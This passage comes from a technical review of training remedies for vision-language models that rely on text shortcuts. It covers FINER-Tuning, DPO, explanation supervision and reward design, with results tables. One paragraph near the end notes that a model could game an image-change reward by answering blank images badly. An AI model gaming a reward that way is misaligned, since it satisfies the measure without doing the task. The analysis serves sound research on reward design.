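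Kulgod and colleagues break the link between an option's wording and whether it is correct, and combine this with curriculum learning, which presents training examples in a planned order. For example, if the generator always made the correct option the most detailed, writing the wrong options in equal detail would remove that clue. Their method reduced the blind score to 2.9 points above chance.

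This is the largest fall in a blind score from any of these remedies. The remedy addresses the statistical shortcut directly, because better training questions change what the model can learn, whereas pruning a test set only improves the measurement. But a low blind score doesn't show that the model has learned to interpret the road, because a model that had learned nothing would also score near chance. The blind score therefore needs to be read alongside the score with images.

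### Pairing true questions with false ones

Xiao and colleagues use FINER-Tuning to address models' tendency to answer "yes". A language model, Phi-4, takes a true phrase from a long image caption, such as "car with yellow bumper", and changes one detail to make a false one, such as "car with chrome bumper". Both phrases become questions about the same image, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. For the question with the false phrase, the accepted answer begins with "No" and gives the correct detail, while the rejected answer confirms the false detail.

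The model then trains on up to 160,000 of these examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \Delta = \log p(A^+ \mid V, I) - \log p(A^- \mid V, I)$$

Here A⁺ is the accepted answer, A⁻ is the rejected one, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the gap between the two answers in a frozen copy of the original model, and β is 0.1. When training starts, the model's gap equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so the loss is 0.69. If the model widens its gap by 10 in favor of the accepted answer, the loss falls to 0.31.

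Suppose the model instead favors "Yes" by an extra 1.0 on every question. Its loss falls to 0.31 on the true question but rises to 1.31 on the false one, for an average of 0.81. A blanket preference for either answer therefore makes the average loss worse.

A model might still learn to recognize false questions by their wording, since changing one detail can make a phrase less plausible. Xiao and colleagues used different language models to write the training data and the benchmark, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Running the benchmark without images would show how much of the risk remains.

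InternVL3.5-14B's score on their paired benchmark, a counterfactual test, rose from 74.5% to 80.0% on questions about several objects and from 47.0% to 71.2% on questions about several relations. On questions that assume a false detail, it rose from 21.8% to 30.1%, which is still low.

Xiao and colleagues also used *NaturalBench*, where the photo changes as well as the question, so a model can't pass by using the wording alone. InternVL3.5-14B improved from 30.7 to 35.5 and LLaVA-1.6 from 15.7 to 19.8. The smaller InternVL model gained 0.7 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained nothing. These gains are uneven, but they are the best evidence that any of these remedies makes a model's answers depend more on the image.

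One experiment compared DPO with ordinary imitation of the accepted answers. All the results are for InternVL3.5-8B, and RePOPE is a corrected version of POPE:

| Training | Several objects | Several relations | False detail assumed | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| Imitation, false questions only | 47.4 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| Imitation, true and false questions | 37.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
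| DPO, false questions only | 75.8 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, true and false questions | 76.5 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

Imitating answers to only false questions probably taught the model to say "No" too often, which would explain the fall on RePOPE. Adding true questions fixed that, but the score on questions about several objects fell to half its original level, so a yes/no bias can't be the whole explanation. The model may have become too used to the form of the training answers to handle the benchmark's five options.

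DPO has access to the rejected answers, which imitation never uses, so the two methods differ in both the loss and the information available. The table therefore doesn't establish that the response-only loss wastes good data, but it does show that well-paired data aren't enough by themselves.

### Supervising the reasoning

A longer response can include the reasons for an answer, so the response-only loss covers those reasons too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, where the model decides whether an image makes a persuasive case for a message. One model used a shortcut that a blind test would miss. For the message "Make coffee at home", it called a picture persuasive because the picture contained a coffee machine, although people had rated it unpersuasive.

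Larger teacher models wrote explanations for 823 images so that a smaller model could learn a better rule. For each image, each teacher received the correct label and seven different prompts, which produced about 5,700 explanations per teacher. The prompts varied in whether they asked for evidence on both sides or only supporting evidence, and in whether they concerned the whole scene or details. The smaller model then learned to write the explanation followed by the label.

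Lee and colleagues measured the shortcut as the share of "Yes" answers justified mainly on the grounds that the picture contains something related to the message, with no account of how this would persuade anyone. GPT-6 Astra classified the explanations, and its classifications agreed with human judgments 90% of the time.

They also ran a counterfactual test. An image editor weakened the evidence that the explanation cited, and they checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. As a control, they made visible edits that shouldn't affect persuasiveness. The last column, calculated from their results, subtracts the score for these irrelevant edits:

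| Model | Shortcut share of "Yes" answers, before → after | Confidence fell when cited evidence changed | Same, minus irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.57% → 25.74% | 75.4% → 66.5% | 24 → 15 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.47% → 12.64% | 82.1% → 70.0% | 29 → 17 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.85% → 11.35% | 79.5% → 57.2% | 21 → 16 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.83% → 4.43% | 63.4% → 69.3% | 9 → 28 points |

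For every model, one measure improved while the other worsened. Three models wrote fewer shortcut explanations, but their answers also became less dependent on the evidence they cited. Both measures rose for Gemma.

Gemma's increase in shortcuts is also tiny in absolute terms. The test sets had about 206 images, and the published accuracy figures imply that Gemma answered "Yes" to about 153 of them before training and 100 afterwards. The rise from 1.83% to 4.43% is therefore an increase from about three shortcut explanations to four. In Phi the number fell from about 93 to 25, a real change in what the model writes.

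Whether Phi's decisions changed in the same way is much less clear. The measure counts reasons on the page, and a model can learn to write better reasons without using them. The teachers also knew the right label, so the student may have learned to justify an answer well. Training on explanations produced about the same accuracy as training on labels alone, with a balanced accuracy of 72.5–75.7% compared with 72.1–74.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images.)

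### Why rewarding the right answer repeats the problem

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses, but a reward for the correct final answer has the same gap as the response-only loss, because it doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. In one respect it can be worse. Suppose 90% of plates are white, and a model that ignores the image answers "white" with probability q and "blue" otherwise. Its average reward is

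$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

This is highest when q is 1, so the reward trains the model to answer "white" every time. Under the response-only loss, the best q for such a model is 0.9, so it answers "blue" one time in ten.

Those occasional "blue" answers matter because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With four attempts per question, a model that answers "blue" 10% of the time produces a mixed group 34% of the time. At 1%, this falls to 4%. If the model always answers "white", all four answers to a photo of a blue plate are wrong and GRPO learns nothing from it, whereas the response-only loss would make its largest correction on that photo.

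A model that used the image would earn the full reward of 1, so the shortcut isn't the best solution here either. But the model may stop producing the answers that would lead it to the better rule.

Zafar and colleagues looked for this effect in three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions with images. They used 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that changed when they swapped in another image from the same benchmark. The middle two columns are averages calculated from their results:

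| Version | Correct image | Blank image | Swapped image | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Reward training, text only | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Reward training with images | 58.8% | 46.2% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

The version trained with images had the highest accuracy and the lowest image sensitivity. It answered only 9 more of the 400 questions correctly than the original did. With blank images it answered 11 more correctly, so the improvement needed no visual information.

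The cause is clearer for PMC-VQA, because this version was trained on questions from that dataset. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct image, but from 29% to 48% with a blank one. It looks very much like the model learned a statistical shortcut from the training questions, as in the experiment with VSI-Bench's templates.

The sensitivity figure is harder to interpret. Zafar and colleagues conclude that 60.2% of the answers did not depend on the image, but an answer can stay the same because it is correct for both images. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads both scans correctly gives the same answer twice. On VQA-RAD, sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, while the advantage of the correct image over a swapped one grew from 9 to 17 points, so the trained model may simply have changed its answers less erratically.

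On PathVQA, the text-only version scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the correct ones. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in favor of the swapped images to 5 points in favor of the correct ones. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the study for general readers, attributes the difference to the image having become a distraction.

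Lee and colleagues also tested an answer-only reward. After that training, editing the cited evidence lowered the models' confidence 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 75.1% before. The margin over irrelevant edits shrank from 21 points to 13, but the margin over random edits hardly changed. So there is some support for a loss of sensitivity, but how much depends on which edits serve as the control.

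### Rewarding use of the image

One way to make a reward depend on the image is to use tasks that can't be solved from text alone. *V-GIFT* tried this by applying GRPO to its added tasks after instruction tuning. This didn't damage the model, whereas imitation at the same stage did. The average score was 58.0 with GRPO, 57.8 without the added tasks, and 58.7 when the tasks were part of instruction tuning. GRPO's 0.2-point gain over the model without the added tasks is too small to show that the reward helped.

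A reward could also cover a counterfactual pair and equal 1 only if the model answers correctly for both the white plate and the blue one. A model that ignores the image and answers "white" with probability q would then receive q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 0.25 and falls to zero if it always answers "white". A model that uses the image would still receive 1. Lee and colleagues recommend related training objectives based on edits to the evidence a model cites.

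Pair rewards wouldn't solve the exploration problem. If a model never answers "blue", every attempt at the pair gets zero reward and GRPO again provides no training signal. The model would first need some ability to tell the plates apart, perhaps from supervised tuning on balanced data.

It would be easier to reward a model whenever its answer changes after someone blanks out the image, since that needs no second photo. But a model could earn this reward by giving bad answers to blank images while still guessing on real ones. The visual contribution in L2T's evaluation has the same weakness.

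### Comparing evidence and cost

| Remedy | Cue it targets | Blind or counterfactual evidence | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only tasks | Questions that text can answer | Tests of language priors, with mostly tiny gains | 3–10% more training examples |
| Perturbed inputs | Misleading or irrelevant additions | Large gains with altered inputs, including some new kinds | Extra passes through the network to find harmful perturbations |
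| Rewritten multiple-choice data | Clues in the options | Blind score fell from 66.9 to 2.9 points above chance | Rewriting the questions |
| True and false question pairs | Saying "yes" to false details | Large gains on edited questions, uneven gains on *NaturalBench* | Up to 160,000 generated examples and a reference model |
| Supervised explanations | Treating relevance as persuasion | Answers depended less on cited evidence in three of four models | Teacher explanations and longer responses |
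| Reward for correct answers | None | Blank-image accuracy rose as much as normal accuracy | Several sampled responses per question |

FINER-Tuning has the strongest evidence because it improved results on both edited questions and pairs of different photos without lowering average scores on general benchmarks. For multiple-choice data, rewriting the options is a more direct fix, and a blind test can easily check whether the clues are gone.

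The image-only tasks are the easiest to add to an existing dataset. At the 10% setting, they lengthened one LLaVA-1.5 training run on four H100 GPUs from about 12 hours to 14. L2T adds even less training time.

The studies used different models and mostly different tests, but three of the remedies were tested on MMStar. L2T raised scores there by 0.4 to 1.7 points, the image-only tasks by 0.1 to 1.1 and FINER-Tuning by 0.3 to 1.6. These ranges overlap, so on that benchmark the resources each remedy requires are a better reason than accuracy for choosing among them.
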